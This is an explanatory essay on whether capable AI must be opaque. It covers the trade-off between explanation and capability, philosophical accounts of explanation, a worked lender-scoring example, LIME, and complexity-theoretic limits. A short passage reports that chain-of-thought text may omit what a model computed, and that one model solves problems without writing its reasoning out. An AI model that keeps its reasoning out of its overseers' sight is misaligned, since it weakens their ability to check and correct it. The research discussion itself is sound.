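# Must Capable AI Be Opaque? The Limits of Explanation and What Explanation Requires

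## The argument that explanation costs capability

Explainability, in artificial intelligence, is the degree to which people can get a correct and usable account of why a system produced an output. Opacity is the lack of such an account. Both words entered public debate as banks, hospitals and public agencies took up machine learning, in which software derives its rules from examples. People affected by the results wanted reasons, and the developers often had none to give. Much of the dispute since then has been about whether requiring explanations limits capability. If the most capable systems are also the hardest to explain, requiring every system to be explainable may force developers to build weaker ones.

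David Weinberger, a writer and senior researcher at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, made that case in a January 2018 Wired op-ed, *Don't Make AI Artificially Stupid in the Name of Transparency*. In a longer version, which the news site Quartz reported on, he argued that people who build a model by hand limit it to a set of variables small enough to grasp, while machine learning doesn't have to. It can produce models that predict medical conditions accurately but "cannot be reduced enough for humans to understand or to explain them".

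Weinberger was answering calls for accountability over single decisions. Quartz's examples are an algorithm that sets life insurance rates and a self-driving car that kills someone. Europe had a legal version of this demand in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which was due to apply from May 2018. *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, by Selbst and Powles, described the consternation that the GDPR's provisions on automated decisions were causing among researchers and lawyers. Weinberger belonged to the working group behind *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017), which read the final GDPR as requiring explanation only in very limited contexts. His own objection was broader than any one law. In an interview excerpted by the Berkman Klein Center, he objected to transparency as a "universal solution" to AI's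 ethical problems, but allowed that people will sometimes want AI they can understand.

Weinberger's alternative was to regulate what a system is optimised for. A legislature can decide whether self-driving cars should favour speed or safety without knowing how a neural network works, and can then check whether the cars as a group meet that goal. Quartz noted that this approach suits public-facing products better than it suits NASA when it needs to find out why it lost a particular satellite.

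### What is inside a trained network

A traditional program for reading handwritten digits follows rules that a programmer wrote, such as that a 1 is an upright line and an 8 is a small circle on top of a larger one. In Aeon's *Our world is a black box*, Weinberger contrasts this with machine learning. Developers give the system thousands of images labeled with the correct digits, but no rules about shapes. The system finds statistical relationships among the pixels itself. A roughly vertical run of pixels, for example, counts toward "1" and against "3".

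The usual tool for this is a neural network. A small one might take in the brightness of 784 pixels (an image 28 pixels square) and pass these values to 100 neurons. Each neuron has its own multiplier for each pixel. It multiplies each brightness value by the matching multiplier, adds up the results plus one further number, and passes on the total if it is positive or zero if it is not. Ten output neurons, one per digit, then do similar sums on those 100 results, and the network picks the digit with the highest score. The multipliers and added numbers are the network's parameters, which stay fixed after training. This network has 79,510 of them. The values the neurons compute while processing an image are the network's activations, which change with every input.

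The parameters start out random, so the network's first answers are guesses. The training program runs a batch of images through the network and measures the error as a single number, the loss *L*. It calculates how the loss would change if each parameter *w* moved slightly, then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, replacing *w* with *w* − η·∂*L*/∂*w*, where η sets the size of the step. It repeats this many thousands of times, and nothing in the procedure favours parameters that mean something to a person.

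Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, learn in the same way, by predicting the next fragment of text, and have billions of parameters or more. Many of them write out some reasoning before they answer, which researchers call the chain of thought. The model computes this text just as it computes the answer, and the text may leave out some of what the model computed. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into the chain of thought.

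Whoever runs a neural network can see all its neurons, connections and activations, as the Astral Codex Ten post *The Story So Far* points out, but nobody really knows how it works. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, compares making such a system to growing a plant. He says that developers set the conditions and afterwards find "vast matrices of billions of numbers" inside.

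Being able to calculate the small network's output is not enough to understand the network. A reader who worked through the 79,510 parameters by hand could confirm that it will answer "7" for a certain image, but she would learn very little about why. To find out which pen strokes mattered, whether a shorter crossbar would have changed the answer to "1", or what sort of 7 the network tends to get wrong, she would have to repeat the calculation for other images. The parameters aren't labelled, and the effect of each one depends on the rest. Understanding the network would mean being able to answer such questions with less calculation than running it takes.

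### Sources of opacity and the scope of an explanation

*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) defines opacity as the difficulty, and sometimes the impossibility, of understanding why AI systems make the decisions they make. The complexity described above is one cause. Another is secrecy, as when a lender scores applicants with a five-line rule and refuses to publish it. A third is the reader's lack of training. If the lender publishes the rule as a table of regression coefficients, a statistician can read it but most applicants can't. Publishing the five-line rule, or rewriting the table in plain words, doesn't change the accuracy of the lender's model. Weinberger's argument therefore applies only to opacity caused by complexity, though people who complain about "black boxes" often don't say which cause they mean.

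An explanation can also be global, covering everything a system does, or local, covering one output. In an example from Doshi-Velez and colleagues, one loan applicant may be refused because of payment history and another because of insufficient income. Both explanations can be correct although neither describes the lender's model as a whole. Doshi-Velez and colleagues also propose a test for local explanations. For an input *x*, the AI system predicts *ŷ*, and a separate rule that people can read predicts *ỹ*. The rule is locally faithful if *ỹ* and *ŷ* agree at *x* and still agree when *x* changes slightly, for instance when only the applicant's race changes. The rule need not hold for a very different case, just as an explanation of how a doctor treated a frail, elderly patient need not apply to a young cancer patient.

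### The argument in four steps

Weinberger was writing for general readers and did not number his premises. In order, they are roughly these:

1. A capable model succeeds by using very many weak, interacting regularities.
2. An account that a person can follow must leave most of them out.
3. Requiring such an account for every output therefore forces developers to use a simpler model.
4. So the demand for explanation is a demand for less capability.

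In Aeon, Weinberger gives a medical example of the first step. A pattern of veins in a retinal scan might predict arthritis, but only if fifty other factors in the patient's record have particular values, and those values may depend on one another. No doctor could keep such a rule in mind. AI Frontiers' more recent commentary *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the point more generally, arguing that AI models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, in which huge numbers of components affect one another through weak connections. It cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, programmers would have solved the problem long ago.

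Detecting pedestrians plausibly requires thousands of faint regularities, but predicting loan defaults may not. Comparing readable and unreadable models on the same task can test this, since a short scoring rule that predicts as well as a network shows that the task doesn't need so many. Inspecting networks also provides evidence, though what it shows is already disputed. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that researchers can now understand most neurons in models of up to trillions of parameters. Neurons that make sense individually could still combine in ways that nobody can follow.

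The second step is that compressing a model into a short explanation loses information. AI Frontiers observes that a leading model's parameters fill terabytes, while an explanation that fits in a person's short-term memory is about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. The explanation is therefore at least a billion times smaller. If so short a text captured the model's behaviour, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model in the first place. On this view, the short text leaves out the rare and awkward cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

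How much a short explanation loses depends on how evenly the regularities contribute to the predictions, which the size of the file does not determine. Suppose a prediction depends on 1,000 independent factors that each account for an equal share of the variation in outcomes. Naming the top ten then covers 1 per cent of the variation. If instead each factor accounts for half as much as the one before it, the top ten cover 99.9 per cent. Interactions between factors increase the loss, because 1,000 factors form 499,500 pairs. Mathematical proofs about the limits of compression can establish only what must be lost in the worst case, so judging the ordinary case requires looking at what happened when machines outperformed experts, and whether the experts could afterwards learn how.

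The argument depends mostly on its third step, which Doshi-Velez and colleagues give some support. They write that requiring explanations might cause a system to reject a solution that nobody can reduce to a set of factors people understand. They add that even without such a requirement, a cautious official might discard the best decision for one that is easier to defend. But the same report, published two months before Weinberger's op-ed, also describes a way around this problem. A developer can leave the AI system unchanged and build a second system that explains it by varying the inputs and recording which changes alter the result. A regulator could also require faithful explanations only for a certain proportion of cases or in certain contexts, and allow more complex logic in the few cases that need it.

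If that works, step 3 fails for local explanations and holds only if the model itself must be readable or the account complete. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *Algorithmic Explainability*, doubt that it works. They call explainable AI "fool's gold" and argue that the honest alternative, a model that people can interpret directly, will in some cases be less accurate. Step 3 therefore depends on what an explanation must contain, and on experiments that measure whether after-the-fact explanations match what the system computed. Weinberger has since softened his position somewhat. In *A Plea for Inexplicability* (2023), he writes that explanations are "tools, never complete, and always approximate", and that they need only be accurate enough for the task at hand. For example, nobody can say exactly how long a coin will take to fall from the Leaning Tower of Pisa, since passing pigeons stir the air,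 and nobody minds. He adds that he does not oppose work on making models more interpretable.

Even if the first three steps hold, the fourth depends on what "capability" means. *Machine learning could be fundamentally unexplainable*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks why anyone would give up unknown amounts of accuracy for explainability. One commenter replied that explainability could act as regularisation, a restriction during training that stops a model from fitting accidents in its data, in which case the restricted model may do better on new cases. Explanations can also help people catch mistakes, so an explainable model that is slightly less accurate may lead to fewer bad decisions. User studies can test whether this happens, and the text of laws shows whether legislators ever asked for the kind of account that step 3 refers to.

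### Four positions

Writers who accept the argument hold that opacity limits what people can expect from powerful systems. *Machine Learning Widens the Gap Between Knowledge and Understanding* (Weinberger, 2019) argues that to benefit from machine learning, people must stop insisting on always understanding how things happen. Others reach the same conclusion through mathematics. Weinberger's *AI's new type of knowledge*, in KMWorld, discusses the physicist Stephen Wolfram's "computational irreducibility", the idea that for many rules, the only way to learn the outcome is to run them. Sarkar, a researcher at Microsoft and Cambridge, thinks explainability may never catch up with complexity but finds this "less problematic than it seems".

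A second group replies that the argument rests on a mistaken idea of explanation. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that when a court asks a person for reasons, it wants to know how certain factors affected the outcome, not which signals passed through her neurons, and that it need not ask a machine for the flow of bits either. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, accordingly defends explanations that sacrifice completeness so that people can use them. Defenders of this position have to explain what distinguishes a useful but incomplete account, which names the factors that made a difference, from a rationalisation, which merely makes the outcome look reasonable.

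In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. She argues that even in computer vision, where neural networks have brought their largest gains, designers can build some forms of interpretability into a model without losing accuracy. On this view, developers who say a problem needs a complex model have often not tried hard enough to find a simple one.

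The fourth position is about duty, and it doesn't depend on the facts about accuracy. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking in Europe's GDPR* lists the right to an explanation under procedural fairness, next to due process and human oversight, and puts accuracy under a separate heading. American law already requires some explanations on similar grounds. A judge who hands down a criminal sentence must explain it so that the defendant can detect and challenge an error, even though explaining takes time the judge could spend on other cases. Someone could therefore agree with Weinberger that opacity grows with capability and still conclude that a bank owes a refused applicant an explanation, and should use a worse model if its best one cannot provide it.

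## What counts as an explanation

A bank that refuses someone a loan can truthfully cite something in her finances that would have been a good reason to refuse, and still not tell her why it refused. The philosopher Donald Davidson drew the same distinction for human action in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). A person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, "and yet this reason not be the reason why he did it". Suppose a man owes his sister a visit and drives to her town. The visit is a good reason for the trip, but he went to watch football and would have gone even if she had moved away. Davidson argued that a reason someone has is the reason he acts on only if it causes the action.

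When Davidson wrote, many philosophers believed that reasons could not be causes. On their view, saying that Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude makes sense of the kneeling without citing a cause of it. *Reasons, actions, and the will* credits Davidson with demolishing that consensus, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has called the causal view dominant. Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, thinks that several opponents have met Davidson's challenge, but still defends the causal view because people often do what they have reason to do, which would be a great coincidence if their reasons played no part in producing their actions. The dispute matters less for software, because anyone with access to a program can change an input, run it again and see whether the output changes.

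A causal explanation identifies what made the difference to an outcome. A rationalisation makes the outcome look reasonable but cites factors that did not produce it. (Older philosophical texts, following Davidson, use "rationalization" in nearly the opposite sense, for explanations that cite the reasons that caused an action.) A justification gives reasons why the outcome was right, whatever caused it.

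Babic and colleagues illustrate the difference between explaining and justifying with John, who suspects he has a blood-borne disease and gives blood because the transfusion service will test it. His wish to find out explains the donation but doesn't justify it, since his doctor could have tested him without putting other patients at risk. They also imagine a simple, readable rule for allocating donor organs that weighs all the accepted factors but cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Nobody would trust this rule, even though anyone can see why it disadvantages him.

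Babic and colleagues conclude that people need a right to a justification of automated decisions, not a right to an explanation. They compare this to an appeals judge reviewing a trial judge's written reasons without asking what actually motivated the decision. They acknowledge in a footnote that the comparison is limited, because evidence that the trial judge took a bribe would matter. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) explains why we can't ignore causes altogether. If a bank tells an applicant that it refused her because of her low income, her income must have caused the refusal. Otherwise the bank has shown only that it could have had a good reason.

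### Four accounts of explanation

An invented lender makes it easier to compare what philosophers have required of explanations. The lender gives each applicant a score:

score = 0.5 × income in thousands − 4 × missed payments − 6 if the postcode is flagged

The lender approves anyone who scores 10 or more. One applicant has an income of 36,000, one missed payment and a flagged postcode. Her score is 18 − 4 − 6 = 8, so the lender refuses her.

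Carl Hempel, whose account of explanation dominated mid-twentieth-century philosophy of science, held that to explain an event is to derive it from general laws and the particular circumstances. If the lender's formula counts as a law, the refusal follows from it by arithmetic. But a derivation can include facts that are irrelevant to the outcome. Wesley Salmon's example is a man who regularly takes birth control pills. No man who takes them becomes pregnant, so it follows that he won't, but the pills aren't the reason. Similarly, the lender refuses everyone who scores below 10 and has been in a job for less than two years. If the applicant started her job last year, her refusal follows from that true generalisation, although the formula doesn't use length of employment.

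A neural network's parameters and an input would also explain the output by Hempel's standard, since together they entail it. Sheh and Monteath (2018) accept in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* that a printout of all of a network's weights and activations is an explanation of a sort, but one that is usable only for trivial problems.

James Woodward's account excludes irrelevant factors by relying on interventions, which change one factor while holding the others fixed. As Fleisher summarises it, *X* is a cause of *Y* if such a change to *X* produces a change in *Y* in a variety of circumstances. A man's birth control pills fail this test, because he still doesn't become pregnant if he stops taking them. A developer who adopts Woodward's account has to find out which changes to the input would have changed the output. That requires permission to rerun the system many times,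 but not a readable description of its inner workings.

Peter Lipton observed that people who ask why something happened often want to know why it happened rather than a particular alternative. A good answer cites a causal difference between the two. The applicant might ask why the lender refused her but approved a colleague who has the same income and has also missed one payment. They differ only in postcode, so the answer is the postcode. If she asks why the lender refused her this year but approved her last year, before she missed a payment, the answer is the missed payment. An AI system answering such questions needs to identify the intended comparison, and can leave out everything the two cases share.

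For Bas van Fraassen, an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and the questioner's interests determine which alternative the question has in mind and which kind of factor is relevant. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik 2019) illustrates this with a bank's risk-scoring software. A teller needs to know how to enter a date of birth. The employee who decides on the loan needs to know that an output of 0.794 means a fairly high risk, and a regulator needs to know whether the system associates a foreign place of birth with risk. Only the engineer repairing the system needs to know about the variables inside it. Critics of van Fraassen objected that if interests alone decide what is relevant, an astrologer's answer would count as an explanation for anyone interested in the stars. In a sensible version of the view, the questioner's interests determine only the question, and the answer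 depends on the facts about the system.

None of these accounts requires an explanation to reproduce the thing it explains. Hempel's comes closest because it demands a complete derivation, but that derivation covers one event and need not reproduce the lender. The accounts differ over how much a short answer may omit, which matters when the lender has to write to the applicant.

### One refusal, three explanations

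Suppose the lender considers three letters to the applicant. It could blame her short time in her job, blame the missed payment, or print the whole formula. We can compare the letters by changing details in her application and seeing whether the decision changes.

| Change to the application | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | Refuse |
| Ten years in her job instead of one | 8 | Refuse |
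| No missed payment | 12 | Approve |
| Postcode not flagged | 14 | Approve |
| Income of 40,000 instead of 36,000 | 10 | Approve |

The letter about her job is a rationalisation. Many lenders do care about job stability, so she may well believe it, and she may stay in a job she dislikes to qualify next year, even though her score will still be 8.

The missed payment given in the letter is a real cause, since she would have had the loan without it. But the letter can still mislead her, because she is likely to infer that the lender turns down people with her income who have missed a payment, which is false. Someone across the street, outside the flagged area, could have the same income and two missed payments, score 18 − 8 = 10, and get the loan. The flag lowers a score by as much as losing 12,000 of income would. A person who has never missed a payment needs to earn 32,000 in a flagged postcode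 and only 20,000 elsewhere. If most people in the flagged postcodes belong to one ethnic group, the letter leaves out the fact she would need to complain of discrimination.

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the system computed, regardless of how convincing it sounds. The letter about her job is not faithful at all. The letter about the missed payment is faithful in what it includes, but its omissions cause harm. A lender could avoid that harm without printing the formula by naming every factor that would have reversed the decision if it alone had been different in a realistic way. Here those factors are income, the missed payment and the postcode, which fit in one sentence.

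The third letter fully describes how the lender computed her score. It is a global explanation, so she must put in her own details to learn what happened to her. It also gives no reason for the six-point penalty. To judge whether the penalty is fair, she would have to know where it came from. The lender might have derived it from past defaults or copied it from a competitor. Sheh and Monteath treat this as a different depth of explanation, distinguishing how a system used a person's attributes from how training data and background knowledge produced the system.

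Even in this small example, testing one factor at a time can miss factors that matter. Take a man with an income of 26,000, one missed payment and a flagged postcode, whose score is 3. Removing the missed payment raises his score to 7, and removing the flag raises it to 9, but neither change gets him the loan. Removing both raises it to 13, and he gets the loan. An investigator who only checked whether each factor reversed the decision would wrongly conclude that the missed payment and the postcode didn't matter. To see that they did, she has to look at the score as well, or change factors together.

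### Explanations produced after the fact

All three letters are post-hoc, since the lender writes them after the decision, but only one is a rationalisation. Writers on AI often treat the two ideas as the same. Sheh and Monteath call an explanation introspective if its information comes from the process that made the decision and keeps its meaning. They call it "post-hoc rationalisation" if the information comes from an outside observer who treats the system as a black box.

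An explanation produced after the event, by people who took no part in it, can still identify the cause, so being post-hoc doesn't make it a rationalisation. Investigators of a train crash test the recovered brakes, compare the train with others that stopped in time on the same track, and may establish that it would have stopped if one valve had not stuck. A rationalisation can also be written in advance, as when a lender prints "short employment history" on its refusal letters before it has scored anybody. People can be sincere but wrong about what caused their own behaviour, so an account isn't reliable merely because it comes from the decision-maker.

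Sheh and Monteath have a better argument for caution. Infinitely many explanations fit any single decision, as infinitely many curves pass through one point, and a user may be unable to tell which one matches the process inside. This is a strong objection to explanations that only agree with an output. Interventions rule out many of these explanations. For example, an explanation that cites length of employment can be ruled out if changing the length of employment doesn't change the decision as the explanation predicts.

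LIME, a widely used method for explaining AI, works in roughly this way. It takes one input, such as a loan application, and makes many slightly altered copies. It runs the black box on each copy and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The features with the largest coefficients become the explanation. Applied to the invented lender's scores, LIME would recover the weights 0.5, −4 and −6 and give length of employment a weight of zero. In a case Fleisher cites, a classifier seemed good at telling wolves from huskies, but LIME showed that it was relying on the snow in the background.

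A neural network rarely computes a linear formula, so LIME can only approximate what it does. Babic and colleagues regard the result as a rationalisation. They point out that a straight line can touch a curve at one point but can't follow it everywhere, so two applicants, Steve and Stacey, will get different coefficients from the same network. That difference alone does little to show that the explanations are rationalisations, because a curve has different slopes in different places. An extra thousand in income may change the network's output a great deal for Steve and hardly at all for Stacey, in which case identical explanations would be wrong for at least one of them.

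In Fleisher's more careful version of the objection, the explaining model computes a different function from the black box and sometimes predicts a different result, so it probably gives little real understanding. Fleisher accepts both premises but denies that the conclusion follows. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they took up negligible space and did not attract one another. No such molecules exist, but people who learn the law still come to understand something true about pressure and temperature. Setting the attraction to zero also shows that it hardly matters under ordinary conditions. LIME similarly sets the influence of minor features to zero. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) also argues that imperfect post-hoc accounts can contribute to scientific understanding, though it limits the argument to openly accessible predictive models used in science and excludes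 generative AI.

The comparison is a good answer to the claim that post-hoc methods must fail, but it is less reassuring about any particular explanation. Scientists know when the ideal gas law breaks down, but Sheh and Monteath say the only general way to find where an outside explanation departs from the system is to keep probing. Fleisher acknowledges that LIME and rival methods often disagree about which features mattered most to a decision, and that some fail under deliberate attack.

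Fleisher counts LIME's focus on small changes as a strength, because a loan applicant can act on advice about a small rise in income. But choosing factors for their usefulness to the applicant can also hide grounds for complaint. She can't easily move house, so a lender that reports only what she could change would again leave out her postcode.

### Whether the demand misreads explanation

If an explanation need not be a copy, a demand for explanations does not necessarily require a model simple enough to read. Some philosophers go further and argue that critics of black boxes have misidentified what they want. Maya Krishnan, in *Against Interpretability* (2020), contends that "interpretability" and related words have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. She also argues that interpretability is one possible solution to problems such as discrimination, and that people have mistaken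 it for the problem itself. A regulator who suspects the invented lender of discrimination could test for it without reading the formula, by resubmitting a thousand old applications with only the postcode changed and counting how many decisions flip.

Fleisher answers the complaint about meaning by defining a model as interpretable to someone if that person can understand it well enough, so one model can be interpretable to its developer and not to an applicant. "Well enough" is vague, but regulators already work with "safe enough", which is also vague. Krishnan's point about solutions is harder to dismiss, and the regulator's test supports it. But the test still depends on a causal question, and the regulator must know that the lender uses postcodes before she thinks of changing them. An applicant also couldn't learn why the lender refused her from a count of a thousand decisions. Krishnan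 gives good reason to ask what each explanation is for, but this weakens a blanket demand for readable models more than it weakens the case for answering the applicant's question.

Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, makes a related case about science. She starts with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, a checkerboard with two kinds of coin. A coin moves if fewer than 30 per cent of its neighbours are of its own kind, and after several rounds the board is segregated. People learn the same thing from the model whether it runs on a computer or with real coins, so not knowing those details does no harm. The model's limitation at first was the lack of evidence that such preferences drive people to move. Sullivan calls this lack link uncertainty, and argues that it does more than opacity to stop scientists from understanding the world through a machine-learning model.

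Sullivan applies the idea to Deep Patient, a neural network trained on the records of about 700,000 patients that predicts conditions including severe diabetes and schizophrenia. The network shows that past records can be enough to predict schizophrenia, and researchers can learn this without tracing its weights. To learn why certain entries in the records go with schizophrenia, they need medical evidence about those entries. Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, challenges the role Sullivan gives to link uncertainty and treats machine-learning models as phenomenological models, which describe regularities without claiming to capture the mechanism behind them.

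Even if Sullivan is right about science, her argument does not apply to the refused applicant, who wants to know why the lender's system refused her. That is a question about the system, and Sullivan concedes that opacity can prevent people from understanding how a model works. Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* makes the same distinction between explaining how a model works and explaining how the world works. Sullivan's argument therefore defends a researcher who uses an opaque model to study disease, but a hospital that uses the same model to turn a patient away needs a different defence.

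Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, keeps the demand but divides it into three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm a system follows, structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm, and run transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data. The invented lender's published formula gives functional transparency, but it would not reveal a programming error that counts each missed payment twice or a clerk's mistake that put the applicant in the wrong postcode. To find the clerk's mistake, she needs the record of her own run, which may be easy to supply even when nobody can summarise the algorithm.

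Creel doesn't think scientists are confused when they ask for more. At the Large Hadron Collider, software discards all but about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions detected each second, and some physicists have called the prospect of handing that choice to neural networks a nightmare. They want to check that the software isn't throwing away discoveries. Creel thinks partial transparency is worth having, but the part that is transparent has to suit the purpose. So anyone who insists on following every step of every system can fairly be accused of misunderstanding explanation, but someone who asks what made the difference in her case can't.

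### When thousands of factors each matter a little

The invented lender uses three factors, each large enough to reverse a decision. Weinberger's argument was about systems that don't work like this. Suppose instead that a lender's network in effect adds up 2,000 small facts about an applicant, such as the hour at which she usually shops. Each fact lowers her score by 0.01 points, and she falls exactly one point short. She would need to change at least a hundred of the facts to get the loan. Any hundred would be enough, and there are more than 10^170 ways to choose them. A letter that named four of the facts would be true, but changing all four would gain her only 0.04 points. Every account of explanation described above permits a short answer, but in this case a short answer may not name anything important.

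One solution is to describe the factors at a higher level. No single molecule makes a difference to the pressure in a tyre, but the temperature does, and anyone can test this by heating the tyre. If 1,500 of the applicant's 2,000 facts are signs of irregular income, "your income is irregular" is a short causal explanation, and the lender can test it by altering those 1,500 facts together. This works only when the small factors fall into groups that people have a name for. Fleisher himself expects many features that neural networks track to be so complex that they would look inscrutable or arbitrary even once identified.

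Lipton's contrasts also help in some cases. Comparing the applicant with one person the lender approved rules out every fact they share, but hundreds of differences may remain. If the facts also interact, as in Weinberger's retinal scan example, a finding about her may not hold for anyone else.

The lender could still truthfully tell her that no small set of factors decided her application, and how far she was from the threshold. She would then know that correcting one entry in her file is unlikely to help. She could also ask whether a factor she suspects, such as her postcode, counted against her. That question has a short answer even if the refusal as a whole may not, provided that someone can run the system again with a different postcode. The test needs care, because other facts among the 2,000 on file, such as the shops she uses, may reveal where she lives, and changing only the postcode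 would leave them in place.

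## Mathematical arguments that full explanation is impossible

A lender whose network adds up 2,000 small facts could print them all with their weights, but nobody could keep the list in mind. A shorter description of this network might exist, but several researchers have tried to prove that no short text can reproduce everything a sufficiently capable system does. Their proofs require a way to measure the length of the shortest possible description.

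### Kolmogorov complexity

The usual measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. For a function *g*, which assigns an output to every input, the definition is

K(*g*) = min { |*p*| : U(*p*, *x*) = *g*(*x*) for every input *x* }

Here *p* is a program, |*p*| is its length, and U is a universal computer, which can run any program. Switching to a different universal computer changes K by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between the two. No general procedure can calculate K, so researchers have to estimate it, usually with a compression program.

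*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a text that repeats "01" a million times. The text is two million characters long, but a one-line program can print it, so its complexity K is tiny. The results of two million coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. Because repetition adds little to K, K is a fairer measure of complexity than file size.

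### Rao's theorems

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an AI system as a function *f* and an explanation as a second function *g* that takes the same inputs, approximates *f* and is simple enough for people to understand. Rao measures complexity by K and uses a threshold *k* for the most complexity a person can handle. The main result, the Complexity Gap Theorem, is that any explanation with K(*g*) < K(*f*) − *c* differs from *f* on at least one input, where *c* is a constant that depends only on the choice of universal computer.

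Suppose *g* gave the same output as *f* on every input. The shortest program for *g* would then also compute *f*, so K(*f*) could not be larger than K(*g*), which contradicts the assumption. This follows almost entirely from the definition of K(*f*) as the length of the shortest exact description of *f*, since a shorter description can't be exact. The constant *c* is unnecessary, because two functions that agree everywhere are the same function and have the same K. The theorem applies to simple systems as much as to complex ones. For example, dropping the postcode penalty from the invented lender's three-factor formula makes it shorter, but some applicant will then get the wrong score.

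An error on one input may hardly matter. Suppose the lender uses nine-digit account numbers and approves 500 of them, chosen at random, regardless of score. Specifying those 500 out of a billion takes about 11,000 bits, so a letter that gives only the formula is about 11,000 bits shorter than any exact description. Yet the letter is wrong for at most 500 accounts in a billion. With eighteen-digit account numbers, the difference in length would more than double, and the share of errors would be a billion times smaller.

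Rao's next theorem is called the error-complexity trade-off, which suggests that explanations get worse as they get shorter. The bound itself is weaker than that. For every *k* below K(*f*) − *c*, the largest mismatch between the model and its best explanation is at least

min *d*(*f*(*x*), *y*), over all inputs *x* and all outputs *y* other than *f*(*x*)

where *d* is the distance between two outputs. If the outputs are "yes" and "no" and the distance between them is 1, the bound is 1, which again means one wrong answer somewhere. If the output is a score on a continuous scale, there are other scores as close as anyone likes to the right one, so the bound is zero. And because *k* doesn't appear in the formula, the bound is the same for an explanation that is slightly too short as for one that is a billion bits too short.

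For smooth functions, Rao does relate length to accuracy. Suppose a model has *d* inputs between 0 and 1, and its output changes at most *L* times as fast as its input. Dividing the input space into a grid and recording one value per cell describes the model to within an error δ, using at most on the order of (*L*/δ)^*d* · log(*L*/δ) bits. With ten divisions per input, the grid has 100 cells for two inputs and 10^20 for twenty. Rao concludes that models with many inputs are particularly hard to explain. But a grid is often a wasteful way to describe a function. The average of twenty inputs is a smooth function, and a one-line formula describes it exactly. Rao also states a lower bound on description length for every smooth function, but a function that always outputs 5 is smooth and can be described exactly in a few words. Rao's result for data that occupy only a small part of the input space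 is more hopeful. If records of 1,000 measurements lie close to a ten-dimensional surface, the exponent is 10 instead of 1,000.

Explaining a model's behaviour near one input is easier than explaining all of it, and Rao tries to quantify the difference. A local explanation has to match the model only within a distance *r* of the input. If *Lr* is no larger than the permitted error, a single constant is enough, and writing it down takes about log(*L*/δ) bits. Rao claims a similar logarithmic length for larger neighbourhoods, by dividing them into small regions with one constant each. But the proof doesn't count the bits needed to store those constants, and their number can grow as fast as in the grid, so the result is sound only for small neighbourhoods.

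The short explanation may be useless there. The lender could tell the refused applicant that anyone with her record and postcode, and an income within 2,000 of hers, scores within one point of 8. This is a correct local explanation by Rao's definition, but she still wouldn't know why she was refused. Rao's definition requires only that an explanation predict the output, while a causal explanation has to identify what would have changed it.

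### Whether trained systems resemble random functions

A counting argument gives a stronger result than the Complexity Gap Theorem. A form with ten tick-boxes can be filled in 2^10 = 1,024 ways. A rule that answers "yes" or "no" to the form must give an answer for each way, so there are 2^1024 possible rules. There are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^100 descriptions of up to 100 bits, which is just under 2^101, and each describes at most one rule. So fewer than one rule in 2^923 (more than 10^277) has an exact description that short.

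Allowing the description to make mistakes hardly helps. If we choose a rule by flipping a coin for each of the 1,024 answers, the chance that a fixed description agrees with it on at least three-quarters of the forms is no more than e^−128. There are nearly 2^101 descriptions of at most 100 bits, so the chance that any of them does so well is below one in 10^25. For almost every rule, then, no such description reaches 75 per cent accuracy, while answering "yes" every time gets about half the forms right.

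Rao proves a general version for random functions of *n* yes/no inputs, in which every sufficiently short explanation is wrong on at least a quarter of the possible input combinations. Rao is wrong to apply it to explanations of almost 2^*n* bits. With twenty inputs there are 1,048,576 combinations, so an explanation slightly over a million bits long could list the answers for a million of them, leaving less than 5 per cent to chance. The calculation in the proof works only up to about 0.18 × 2^*n* bits, or 189,000 bits for twenty inputs.

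All this matters for AI only if trained systems behave like rules chosen by coin flips. A system can't make good predictions on a task whose answers are chosen that way, because the answers already seen carry no information about the rest. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) tested learning on functions of seven yes/no inputs, which have 128 possible combinations and allow about 3 × 10^38 functions. They trained neural networks on 64 of the combinations and tested them on the other 64. A learner that picked at random among all the functions that fitted the training data did no better than chance. The networks did much better than that when the target function was simple.

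To find out why, Mingard and colleagues gave a network random parameters 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They measured a function's complexity by how much a compression method could shrink its list of 128 answers. Simple functions turned up far more often than their share of all possible functions. The researchers then weakened this preference by widening the spread of the random parameters. The altered network still produced the simplest functions about 10^25 times as often as an average function, but after training it made more errors on simple targets than the original network did. Both versions did badly on very complex targets. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) had reported the same preference in a network with two hidden layers of 40 neurons.

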